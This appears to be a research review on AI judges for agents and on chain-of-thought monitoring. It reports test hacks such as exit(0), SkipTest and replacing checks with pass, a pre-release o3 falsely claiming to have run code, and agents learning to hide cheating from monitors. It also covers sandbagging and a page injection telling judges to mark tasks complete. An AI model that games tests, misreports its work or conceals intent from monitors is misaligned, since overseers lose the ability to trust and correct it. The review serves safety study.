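Later judges are more accurate. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 931 attempts at tasks on Android phones. A simple judge that saw the actions and a sample of screenshots was up to 90.9% accurate. When they varied the inputs, adding the page structure to three screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Adding the agent's reasoning raised it by 1.7 points for GPT-5-mini but not for a Qwen model. GPT-5-mini reached 89.9% with three screenshots and both additions, and 91.2% with 16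 smaller screenshots and neither. In this test, a judge lost little accuracy by ignoring the agent's reasoning if it saw enough screenshots.

The same researchers used some of these judges to train a phone agent. A program that checked the phone's state produced the best agent, which completed 54.6% of a set of easy tasks at its peak. Agents trained with the three AI judges peaked between 39.9% and 45.4%. Two of the judges were equally accurate, but the agent did slightly better with the one that passed fewer failed attempts. That advantage disappeared on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so it is only weak evidence that false positives do more harm than false negatives.

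### Reports of actions that never happened

A model can also report actions it had no means of taking. Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, the research organisation Transluce tested an early version that had no tool for running code (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*). The model often claimed to have run Python code, and defended the claim when users questioned it. In one conversation, it wrote that it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models made similar claims more often than its GPT models did.

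The Transluce researchers suggest several possible causes. One is that graders during training may have been unable to check whether the model had used a tool, so a confident claim to have used one might have scored higher than an honest admission that it had not. This would be the hidden-state problem from the previous section, except that the model invents an action instead of suppressing an error.

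Another hypothesis is that o3 may have made up a plausible history because it could no longer see its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's system discarded the reasoning from previous turns, so when a user asked how the model had obtained a number, it no longer had the text in which it had produced that number. The researchers had no access to o3's training and could not confirm either explanation. If the second is right, asking the model to explain itself would have led it to make up more, whereas a log of tool calls would have shown that no code had run.

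A judge that sees only an agent's text can't easily tell when the agent has made something up. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing only an agent's account of its work, while keeping its actions and screenshots the same, made judges pass many more failed tasks. Training an agent against a judge that reads this account could also put pressure on the agent's reasoning.

### Checking claims against records

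A judge should check an agent's claim of success. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) instructs its judge to disregard anything the agent reports only in its closing message, unless the screenshots, actions or tool output support it.

Microsoft's Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), applies a similar rule in two passes. It first scores the attempt against a rubric using the action history, then scores it again with the relevant screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. A lower second score can reveal a false claim. In one shopping task, the second pass found that the agent had miscopied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

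Rosset and colleagues compared this verifier with two older judges on 140 attempts that experts had labelled. The table gives the results when all three used GPT-5.2.

| Judge | What it sees | Failures passed | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Screenshots and final answer | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots and actions | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier | Selected screenshots, actions and final answer | 1% | 32% |

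With its original model, GPT-4o, WebVoyager had passed 45% of the failures, so a better model accounts for much of the improvement. The Universal Verifier also uses a more elaborate rubric and procedure, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of what it sees. On a second set of 106 attempts, the Universal Verifier passed 8% of failures, against 28% and 26% for the others, but it also rejected 31% of the real successes, which a developer who trained only on the attempts it passed would discard.

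Human labels have problems too. When annotators on the second set saw the verifier's verdict and reasons, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether an attempt had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Some had presumably missed a mistake, though others may have deferred to the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also checked 30 attempts that the experts in AgentRewardBench had marked as successes, and judged eight to be failures under their own stricter guidelines.

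A judge that sees only screenshots misses changes that never appear on the screen. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) gives the example of an agent that types the correct formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file is saved, so the saved file is wrong even though each screenshot looks right. The paper's judge can therefore read files and query databases on the live machine. In *OpenComputer* (2026), programs written to check the final state agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks, while an AI judge that inspected screenshots agreed on 95.

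Writing such a program for every task takes time, so Sun and colleagues let their verifier choose what to inspect. On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it passed 7.7% of failed attempts, compared with 15.4% for a judge limited to the recorded observations. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, it passed 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for the judge. The verifier gave no verdict in about a fifth of cases, and the researchers counted these as rejections, which helps to lower its false positive rate. But it also passed more of the successful attempts on AndroidWorld, 87.9% against 69.7%, so a greater tendency to reject cannot explain the whole result.

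Access to the machine did not by itself lower the false-positive rate. Sun and colleagues also tested a method in which a model writes one checking program per task and runs it once. Its false-positive rate was 16.9% on AndroidWorld and 25.9% on OSWorld, about the same as the ordinary judge's. A program can read the wrong file, just as a judge can look at the wrong screenshot, but a verifier that inspects step by step has a chance to notice the mistake.

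### Using the website before judging it

When an agent builds a website, the source code fully describes the product, but a judge may struggle to predict from the code how the site will behave. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a computer-use agent, a model that operates software by mouse and keyboard, try the site first, taking up to 30 actions. The judge then receives the code and a trace of the visit, made up of screenshots, actions and the visiting agent's reasoning. That reasoning is a self-report, but it comes from the tester rather than from the model that built the site.

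The researchers used 6,858 pairs of websites for which real users had picked a favourite. With Gemini 3 Flash as judge, adding the trace gave a modest improvement in agreement with the users:

- 65.6% with the code alone
- 67.6% with the code and a screenshot of the landing page
- 69.1% with the code, the screenshot and the trace

More than half of the gain came from the single screenshot. GPT 5.6 Luna, the other judge, showed no significant gain from any of the additions. Chi and colleagues suspect that this model reads code well but uses images poorly.

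They also trained a reward model on 20,160 earlier pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss with the trace as an extra input. According to the paper's introduction, interaction raised the model's accuracy from 68.2% to 70.2%. The paper's detailed results give 69.7% for a reward model with the full code and 70.8% for the best one with interaction, so the benefit was between one and two points. A reward model given the trace but none of the code reached 69.0%, nearly as accurate as the one given the full code.

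Interaction helped more when the judge had to find faults. For 222 versions of various games, the researchers compiled 412 requirements, such as the player being able to stand on platforms, and checked by hand whether the game met each one. A judge that could only read the code identified 63.0% of the unmet requirements, while the best judge that could also play the game, GPT 5.6 Sol, identified 71.1%. Both recognised a little over 90% of the requirements that were met. Averaging the two categories gives the paper's headline figures of 77.0% and 81.6%.

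Better feedback also led to better software. An agent that could play each game between repairs fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, while one that could only reread its code fixed 55.4%. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a website-writing model against the reward model that saw only traces. Its code was 35.7% shorter than that of a model trained against a code-only reward model, and 11.5% of its sites failed to build, compared with 18.7%. A reward model that never sees the code cannot directly favour longer code, as one that reads it can come to do. Among sites that worked well enough to display, training also raised the rate at which an automated judge preferred the model's sites to the original model's by 6.7 points.

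### What a full record costs

The evidence so far favours giving judges more environment records, but long records are hard to use. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people using desktop software, with a median length of 121 steps. Annotators recorded pairs of similar tasks, and the researchers created failures by swapping the instructions. In one, the task was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly. The judge only had to find the relevant moment, with no self-report to mislead it.

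Some judges received the whole recording at once, up to 300 screenshots. Others could use tools to open selected parts of it. Each score below is the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures for the harder tasks, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Whole recording at once | Selective reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% |
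| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% |

Selective reading greatly improved GPT-5.5, the best judge in the study, and hurt the two open models. The software and the way it presented images also differed between the two conditions, so selective reading may not explain all of the change. Designers should probably test both arrangements with the model they plan to use. Image quality can also matter. In the phone study, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that, at roughly equal cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very blurred ones.

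Another option is to condense the history before scoring it. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to keep a running list of objects and their properties, such as a mug and its location, and compares the list with the goal. Its estimates of progress had 8% lower error than those of an AI judge that read the trajectory. But the method also calculates the score differently, and all the tasks were in text, so the result is weak evidence about whether a judge of screenshots would benefit from a summary. A summary can also omit a detail the judge needs.

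Cost and time limit how much checking is practical. Chi and colleagues name cost as one of the main obstacles to their method, because the visiting agent calls a model for each action. Comparing two websites can take 60 calls before the judge reads anything. To save money during training, they replaced the visiting agent with a program that clicked and typed at random. This still improved the results, but such a program cannot play most games. Human review is slow. Checking the 850 mismatched recordings in AgentHorizon took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each.

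Full records also expose private information. The phone study used emulated devices with no real accounts, and Chi and colleagues removed personal details from their users' data. But a deployed agent's screenshots could include a user's bank balance or messages from people who never agreed to any review. A narrow check can avoid some of this exposure. For example, a program can report whether a file was saved without sending the judge a screenshot of the whole desktop.

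Tool outputs and web pages contain text that strangers wrote. A page could tell any AI reader to mark the task as complete, and the judge might obey. A screenshot is good evidence that some text appeared on the screen, but not that the text is true. Designers can label such material as quoted content and tell the judge not to take instructions from it, but this works only if the judge complies. For simple facts, using a program to make the comparison is safer, as Sun and colleagues do for their structured checks, because a program that compares two dates is not affected by the text around them.

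## Training a coding model against an evaluator that reads its reasoning

An agent's account of its own work can be strong evidence that it cheated, even though it is weak evidence that it succeeded, because training doesn't reward an agent for writing out a plan to cheat and then working honestly. In March 2025, OpenAI reported how much better a monitor detects cheating when it can read an agent's reasoning, and what happened when the monitor's verdict became part of the reward.

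### What the reasoning added

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) monitored a frontier model from the same family as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini while it trained on coding tasks. In each task, the model had to add a feature to existing software so that all the unit tests (small programs that check parts of the code) would pass. The monitor was GPT-4o, which is much weaker at coding, prompted to judge whether the model in training had tried to hack the tests.

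The model found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. It could call `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run, or raise a `SkipTest` exception to make the testing software skip the tests. Both hacks leave distinctive text in the code, so the researchers could detect them with a text search and check the monitors against the results.

| What the monitor saw | `exit(0)` hacks caught | `SkipTest` hacks caught | Both together | Precision |
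|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Tool calls, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

In calculating precision, a flag counts as correct only if the text search also found one of the two hacks. This understates the monitors' accuracy, because they were looking for any kind of cheating.

The 95% figure covers only these two hacks, which were simple and so common that people soon noticed them anyway. Staff spotted `exit(0)` at the same time as the monitor, but the monitor spotted `SkipTest` first. The monitor was probably more useful for hacks that affected single tasks. In one, the agent decompiled a copy of the solution that someone had forgotten to delete. In another, it replaced parts of a software library so that the checks would pass. Baker and colleagues had found few of these hacks that the monitor missed, but they had not searched systematically,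 so the share it caught is unknown.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a summary of the same work, explains why the reasoning helps. A reviewer may struggle to find a planted bug in 10,000 lines of code, but the agent's reasoning often states the plan outright, sometimes with phrases like "Let's hack". The monitor must still be able to interpret the reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model with the same full view, caught only 12% of instances of the two hacks, partly because it often failed to give a verdict. In the two GPT-4o misses that the paper prints, the monitor identified the suspicious code but judged it acceptable.

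### Putting the verdict into the reward

A monitor that detects cheating this well might also be used to prevent it, by penalising whatever it flags. Baker and colleagues tried this with a less advanced model. They made cheating easy by leaving the tests and the testing software editable, although they told the model in its prompt not to edit them. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test with the model's edits in place but failed at least one after they undid its changes to the tests.

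The GPT-4o monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, not the code or commands. The researchers limited it this way to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and acknowledged that a developer would more naturally show the monitor everything.

One agent received a reward for passing the tests. It cheated more as training went on, and wrote about it so openly that, halfway through, the monitor caught nearly every case. A second agent had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. It produced more honest solutions than the first agent and cheated less, but still at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

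OpenAI published an excerpt from each agent. The agent without the penalty wrote that it could define a function to skip all the tests, and then did so. The penalised agent wrote several paragraphs of ordinary debugging about why a counter had the wrong value. It then replaced the test's check on the counter with `pass`, a Python command that does nothing. The only hint of this in its reasoning was a half-sentence about adapting the test to the program's behaviour.

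A developer can also use a monitor without training on its verdicts, by having the agent try again until the monitor accepts an attempt. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task. Midway through training, the agent without the penalty often failed to produce a single acceptable attempt, so the developer could at least see that something was wrong. The penalised agent always produced one. Early in training it had been the better choice, producing more honest solutions without cheating more. But about a quarter of the way through, the share of its accepted attempts that were cheats began to climb quickly, while the other agent's share stayed low.

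Stopping before that point would capture the benefit, but the researchers could see the change only because they had built tasks in which a program could detect cheating without the monitor. A developer who lacked such a check would see fewer flags but could not tell whether the agent had stopped cheating or had only stopped revealing it in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, though three laboratories have since let graders see models' reasoning by mistake. If users need to see the reasoning, a separate model can summarise it.

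### Why silence pays as well as honesty

The reward in this experiment depended on whether the tests passed and whether the reasoning looked suspicious. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest attempt passes the tests 30% of the time, a cheating attempt always passes, and the monitor flags every stated plan to cheat and nothing else.

| What the agent does | What the monitor reads | Average reward |
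|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | A plan for a repair | 0.3 |
| Cheats and states the plan | A plan to cheat | 0 |
| Cheats without stating the plan | Ordinary debugging | 1 |

The usual training methods sample several attempts and change the policy in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of [log P(reasoning) + log P(actions | reasoning)]

If the average reward is 0.2, a successful honest attempt and a silent cheat both have an advantage of 0.8, so training makes each more likely by the same rule. But honest attempts fail 70% of the time in this example, and each failure makes honest work slightly less likely, so on hard tasks training encourages silent cheating more than honest work.

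This may also explain why the penalty helped at first. Training can reinforce only what the policy already does sometimes. Early on, honest repairs are common and silent cheats are rare, so the penalty mostly moves the agent from open cheating to honest work. Once silent cheats occur often enough, training reinforces them and they become more common.

Baker and colleagues say that hacks as simple as replacing a test with `pass` escaped only because the monitor could not see the agent's actions, including the code it wrote. They also suggest that an agent may need to write out its plan to manage a complicated hack, which would make the hack harder to hide, though they expect this protection to weaken as models improve. Showing the monitor the code doesn't solve the problem entirely. Wong and colleagues trained policies that learned to fool judges that could read every line.

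### Penalties on the output can reach the reasoning

A developer could respond by hiding the reasoning from the grader and penalising only what appears in the final output. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025) tested whether this leaves the chain of thought (CoT) unaffected. Its main experiment gave the small open model Qwen3-4B a puzzle and a command line, and required it to submit an answer to a checking program. The researchers had altered the stored answer so that no honest solution would pass, so the model had to open the program and either read the stored answer or change the check.

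A judge penalised the model for mentioning in its output that it had read the checking program. The judge saw only the short explanation that accompanied each command, not the command itself or the model's reasoning. Even so, the model also mentioned reading the program less often in its reasoning. In a simpler version, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, and it almost disappeared from the reasoning, where the model typically wrote "answer" instead.

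The researchers call this feedback spillover and propose two causes. The same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so learning to avoid a subject in one may carry over to the other. The model also writes the output after the reasoning, and a subject that comes up in the reasoning is more likely to come up again in the output. Reasoning that never raises the subject therefore tends to earn more, and training reinforces it. In a simplified form, the update is

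(r_task + r_penalty) × (g_reasoning + g_output)

where each g is the direction that makes that part of the text more likely. Multiplying this out gives a term r_penalty × g_reasoning, so the penalty acts on the reasoning even though the judge never read it.

Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT*, tested a remedy for each cause. "Mind and face" uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the output, so they share no weights. "Reward targeting" drops the unwanted term and trains with

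r_task × g_reasoning + (r_task + r_penalty) × g_output

They averaged ten runs for each condition in three environments.

| Task | What the penalty targeted in the output | Effect on the reasoning | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a readable answer | Mentions of the checking program | Fewer mentions, though the model still read the answer | Mentions return, reward stays high |
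| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | The fully expanded derivative | The expansion vanishes | Most of it returns, with the same reward |
| Questions with the answer in a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions, though the model still used the hint | Mentions stay, reward falls almost to zero |

The polynomial result is not an example of obfuscation, because the model had stopped writing the expansion altogether rather than hiding it. The researchers conceded this when a reader questioned them. The result still shows that a penalty on the output can change how a model reasons. In the hint task, each remedy also preserved the mentions when used alone, but it reduced the reward.

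Readers of the original note raised reasonable doubts about how far its results apply. The cheating needed little or no reasoning, every successful attempt had to cheat, and the reward encouraged concealment almost directly. A model this small may also barely distinguish its reasoning from its output, and larger models might show less spillover. The penalty also lowered the pass rate from 93.8% to 82.6%. One longer run reached 87% while its reasoning became even less open, so the loss may shrink with more training.

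### How informative the reasoning has to be

Some critics object that reasoning is an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer, even if nobody has trained the reasoning to look good. A model can settle on an answer and then write a justification that had no part in producing it. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it records the process that led to the output, and much of it probably isn't faithful.

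Baker and colleagues reply that a monitor needs only enough information to predict something specific, such as whether the code cheats the tests, rather than the whole process. Monitorability is whether the reasoning provides that information. It also depends on the monitor, since one that reads only English can't use reasoning in French. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that knows the same fact can still follow it.

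How well this reply works depends on how informative the reasoning turns out to be. To measure that, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built three kinds of test:

- **Intervention:** they change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process:** they choose mathematics and physics problems with few known routes to a solution, and check whether the monitor can find one of those routes in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
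- **Outcome:** they use tasks in which the result reveals what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass, the model must have cheated.

The score is the share of cheating attempts the monitor catches multiplied by the share of honest attempts it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating attempts and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25 on average.

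A model that gives the hinted answer might have picked it anyway, so a monitor's score for catching the hint's influence needs a correction. If the model gives that answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 85 hinted answers, or about 71%. The monitor gets full credit if it flags at least 71% of those answers.

Guan and colleagues found that a monitor that saw only an agent's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and final answer, and that a monitor that saw everything generally did best. But in a few frontier training runs, text that the agent seemed to have written in its final response to fool a reward model fooled their monitors. They also found that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

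They also trained models to obfuscate, to check whether the tests would detect it. When they rewarded one model for reasoning that made its actions hard to predict, the score dropped sharply. Much of the drop came from the model writing far less, and some of its reasoning eventually shrank to a single filler word such as "Weasel". Penalising another model for mentioning three specific topics, including reward hacking, had a small effect on only one of 13 evaluations. A developer who checked only a few kinds of behaviour could easily miss obfuscation like this.

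Ordinary reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability in the two frontier runs examined, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose early and then stayed fairly level, though it dipped considerably in the middle of the second run. The original paper also showed a fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) during the o3 run. In the 2026 follow-up, Guan and colleagues traced this fall to noise. The model had almost stopped sandbagging by then, and the method was counting ordinary wrong answers as deliberate. They now use one set of samples to decide which problems show a real effect and another to calculate the score. OpenAI has released most of the tests and says it will report results for future frontier reasoning models for as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring.

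Other papers measure monitorability differently. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) considers whether a person could follow the reasoning. This gives a lower bound on monitorability, because a model might understand text that a person cannot. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks monitoring into a sequence of five conditions and proposes that developers publish an indicator for each, so that outsiders can see which condition failed first.

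### Uninformative reasoning without any penalty

The reply to the faithfulness objection is weaker when the reward favours the wrong behaviour. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models on rewards that contradicted the prompt. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured responses that exceeded it. In another, the prompt called for fair scores for two equally good answers, but the reward favoured a preference for the one from Google's Gemini. In a coding task, the prompt called for correct programs, but the reward favoured programs that passed only some of the tests.

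Neither the reward nor any penalty depended on the reasoning. By the end, the models hacked in at least 93% of attempts on the first two tasks and at least 59% on the third. A monitor that read the prompt and reasoning but not the output flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the word-limit task, the models reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote responses that could be three times too long.

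The agent in OpenAI's experiment also had a faulty reward, but its reasoning revealed its cheating. This may be because it had to find the test files, choose what to change and write the edit, whereas exceeding a word limit takes no planning. If so, the reasoning is most informative when the model could not have misbehaved without it. Guan and colleagues found something similar in a set of tasks with broken tools, where the model only had to falsely claim that it had finished. Some of those false claims did not show up in its reasoning.

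*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures even on tasks that the model needed written reasoning to solve. It distinguishes several levels of necessity for this reasoning, and the failures occurred at the lower levels. An earlier experiment that found near-perfect monitoring very likely involved a higher level.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, make the relationship precise. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property of interest, such as whether the output is a hack. Let δ be the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains by reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. They prove that

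0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

The mutual information, I, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less, because it may misunderstand how the reasoning leads to the output or fail to recognise a hack.

They also show that reasoning can contain a lot of information about the output without helping the monitor. It might reveal which file the agent is about to edit but not that the edit disables a test. So even if a model relies on its reasoning, that reasoning may not help a monitor.

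Their experiments used models with seven billion parameters and a monitor that saw the prompt and the reasoning. In a mathematics task, the checking program accepted any negative number as correct. In one example, the model reasoned to an answer of 1/2 but submitted −50, and the monitor judged the attempt genuine. The monitor became much less accurate during training on this task and on a task of translating mathematics into the proof language Lean, even when its verdict did not affect the reward. Adding the verdict to the reward made the obfuscation worse. In a third task, on programming, the model hacked less for about 400 steps, then resumed once it could evade the monitor, much as OpenAI's agent had.

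### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar and colleagues then added a bonus for reasoning that helps predict the model's own output. The model writes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt earns a bonus based on

log P(output | its own reasoning) − log [average of P(output | reasoning) over all 16 attempts]

If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 on average, the difference in log probability is log 4, or about 1.4. If the model submits −50 regardless of its reasoning, the two probabilities are equal and it earns no bonus. The calculation doesn't require labels showing which attempts were hacks.

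With the bonus, the monitor stayed accurate even though its verdict was still part of the reward. The model never learned to hack the mathematics task, and it stopped hacking the programming task. It hacked the Lean task less but did not stop.

The bonus also helped restore necessary reasoning that earlier training had led a model to leave out. Training GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, to reason briefly had cut the median length of its reasoning from 886 tokens to 256 without reducing its accuracy. But the share of the necessary reasoning that it wrote down, as rated by another model, fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Further training with the bonus raised this share to 0.86, but also increased the median length to 598 tokens.

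This complicates the advice to leave reasoning alone, since the bonus also puts direct pressure on it. However, OpenAI's penalty favored reasoning that looked innocent, while the bonus favors reasoning that matches what the model does. In principle, a model could earn the bonus by copying its answer into its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues did not observe this, but they have not tested the method in a frontier training run.

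Yan and Hewitt address this by telling the model being trained what the reward seems to favour. A language model reads a range of attempts with their scores and describes the apparent rule, and the researchers add that description to the prompt during training. The model being trained then mentions the rule in its reasoning, in one case writing that it needed to produce a buggy solution. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The method makes hacking easier to see but isn't meant to reduce it.

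### How strongly to apply a monitor

The November 2026 study by Wong and colleagues addresses how strong a monitor's penalty should be, which OpenAI's experiment left open. Their policy, a small Qwen model, wrote no reasoning. The AI judges saw its responses, along with a description of the task and of reward hacking in general. Other monitors, called probes, read the numerical activations inside the policy's network.

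They measured the size of the monitor's penalties relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 training steps. Larger penalties suppressed hacking more effectively, but they also gave the policy a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. Policies trained against probes learned to shift their internal activations so that the probes no longer detected hacks. In the setting with the heaviest penalties, 40% of runs degenerated into producing only wrong answers.

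Discarding flagged attempts instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, but the policy still found hacks that the probes had never detected. With judges, discarding instead of penalising made no difference. Stronger judges were harder to evade, and training on easier problems led to less hacking. Without monitoring, 60% of runs on the easiest set of coding problems ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest. Evasion also carried over between judges. Training against one judge cut its accuracy by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30% and 34%.

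Using these lessons, the researchers chose a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In a medical chat task, where the hack was to agree with a patient's wrong diagnosis, this cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance. In a task of writing short biographies, it cut the rate of invented facts by 86.2 points, back to its level before training.

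So penalising outputs can work, at least for a small model on tasks with a known loophole. But because this model produced no reasoning that the penalty could affect, the study cannot show how the same penalties would change our ability to monitor a model that reasons before it answers.

### Grading the reasoning on purpose

Many developers score reasoning because they want a more capable model. A step-by-step reward model, for example, rates each stage of a solution, so a correct answer scores lower if the algebra behind it is faulty. According to Baker and colleagues, earlier studies generally agree that this makes a model more likely to have sound reasoning behind its correct answers, whether or not it gets more answers right. Those studies counted the sounder reasoning as a safety benefit. Baker and colleagues think their results complicate that view, and suggest grading only part of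 the reasoning so that the rest can be used for monitoring.

A more recent method, *AWPO* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), trains models to use tools. It combines a program that checks the format and content of each tool call with an AI judge that scores the reasoning from 0 to 1 for coherence, logic, completeness and factual accuracy. When several attempts produce equally good tool calls, the program cannot rank them, but the judge still can. The method limits the judge's influence so that its errors don't dominate.

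AWPO raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 48.0% before training to 52.1% on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool use. The best method that scored only outcomes reached 48.6%. Adding the judge's score to the program's without AWPO's weighting between the two gave 48.1%. AWPO also gives more weight to problems of medium difficulty, and removing that feature lowered the score by 7.5 points, more than removing any other. The ablation study didn't test removing only the reasoning score, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from grading the reasoning.

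The main experiments measure tool use and general knowledge, but not monitorability. A judge that rewards coherent, logical reasoning, without checking for admissions of misconduct, may well encourage a model to write down more of what a monitor needs. But it would probably also give a low score to a plan that began "Let's hack", so a model could earn more reward by leaving the plan out. Running OpenAI's released tests before and after this kind of training would show which effect is larger.

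## Three laboratories whose graders saw the reasoning by mistake

OpenAI's researchers deliberately let a monitor's verdict on the reasoning affect the reward. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since found that they had mistakenly given graders access to the reasoning in some of their other training runs. This mistake is easy to make because a laboratory trains a model on many kinds of tasks, called environments, and each one needs code that calculates the reward. If that code passes the whole trajectory to a grader instead of only the parts the grader should see, training continues with no sign of an error.

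### Anthropic's repeated exposures

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of customers access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses whether the model might cause serious harm on its own initiative, disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases, the code that saw the reasoning included preference models, another name for reward models. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

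Anthropic acknowledges that this would have put some training pressure on the reasoning, but doesn't know whether it significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons. It thinks this could plausibly have affected the model's ability to work through a problem without writing down the steps and to keep a secret while doing a task.

The company's tests of these abilities don't settle the question. In SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret side task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. When they wrote long reasoning, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning. But Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training, and Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6, so the exposure alone doesn't obviously explain the change.

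In another test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that, at least in mathematics, the model wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. It is no evidence about omissions, because if the reasoning leaves out a plan to cheat, the paraphrase will too.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes two earlier exposures. Graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. A separate technical error later exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. Redwood quotes this second disclosure from the system card, the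 safety document that Anthropic (2026) published with the model in February.

Between those two models, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card stating that it continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The company had therefore stated its policy by December 2025, before the errors in Opus 4.6 came to light.

The error behind the Mythos exposure also affected later models. Readers commenting on the forum copy of Redwood's critique noted that it affected 7.8% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.7 and a much smaller share for Claude Opus 4.8. According to one reader's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, published in late May, that model, with its lower exposure, did not differ significantly from Opus 4.7 in its success on SHADE-Arena or on one group of Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests. But it had less control over its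 reasoning than any Anthropic model had had for some time.

These results are mildly reassuring. If exposure in 8% of episodes had done a lot of damage, removing most of it would probably have produced a visible improvement. But the two models may differ in many other ways, and Opus 4.8 could have inherited habits from earlier models through its training data.

### Access and influence

The same readers disagreed about whether the exposure had put any pressure on the reasoning. One argued that in computer use or office work, the reward depends only on whether the model completed the task. A program that checks the total in a spreadsheet returns the same score whatever the reasoning contains, even if the reasoning is part of its input. In that case, training gives the model no incentive to change its reasoning.

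Others replied that the graders may well have had broader instructions. Developers often include general standards of conduct in a grader's rubric, and a model applying them would mark down a stated intention to cheat. A model might do so even if its instructions mentioned only task completion. Anthropic disclosed that preference models were involved in some cases, which supports this reply, but it didn't give their share of the 8%.

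Access to the reasoning can affect even simple reward code. A program that searches the whole trajectory for the correct answer might find it in the reasoning and pass an attempt that never submitted it. The model would then learn to write candidate answers in its reasoning, which is a different problem from concealment. The 8% figure measures only access, and the share of episodes in which the reasoning changed the reward could be much lower.

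### Google's comparison

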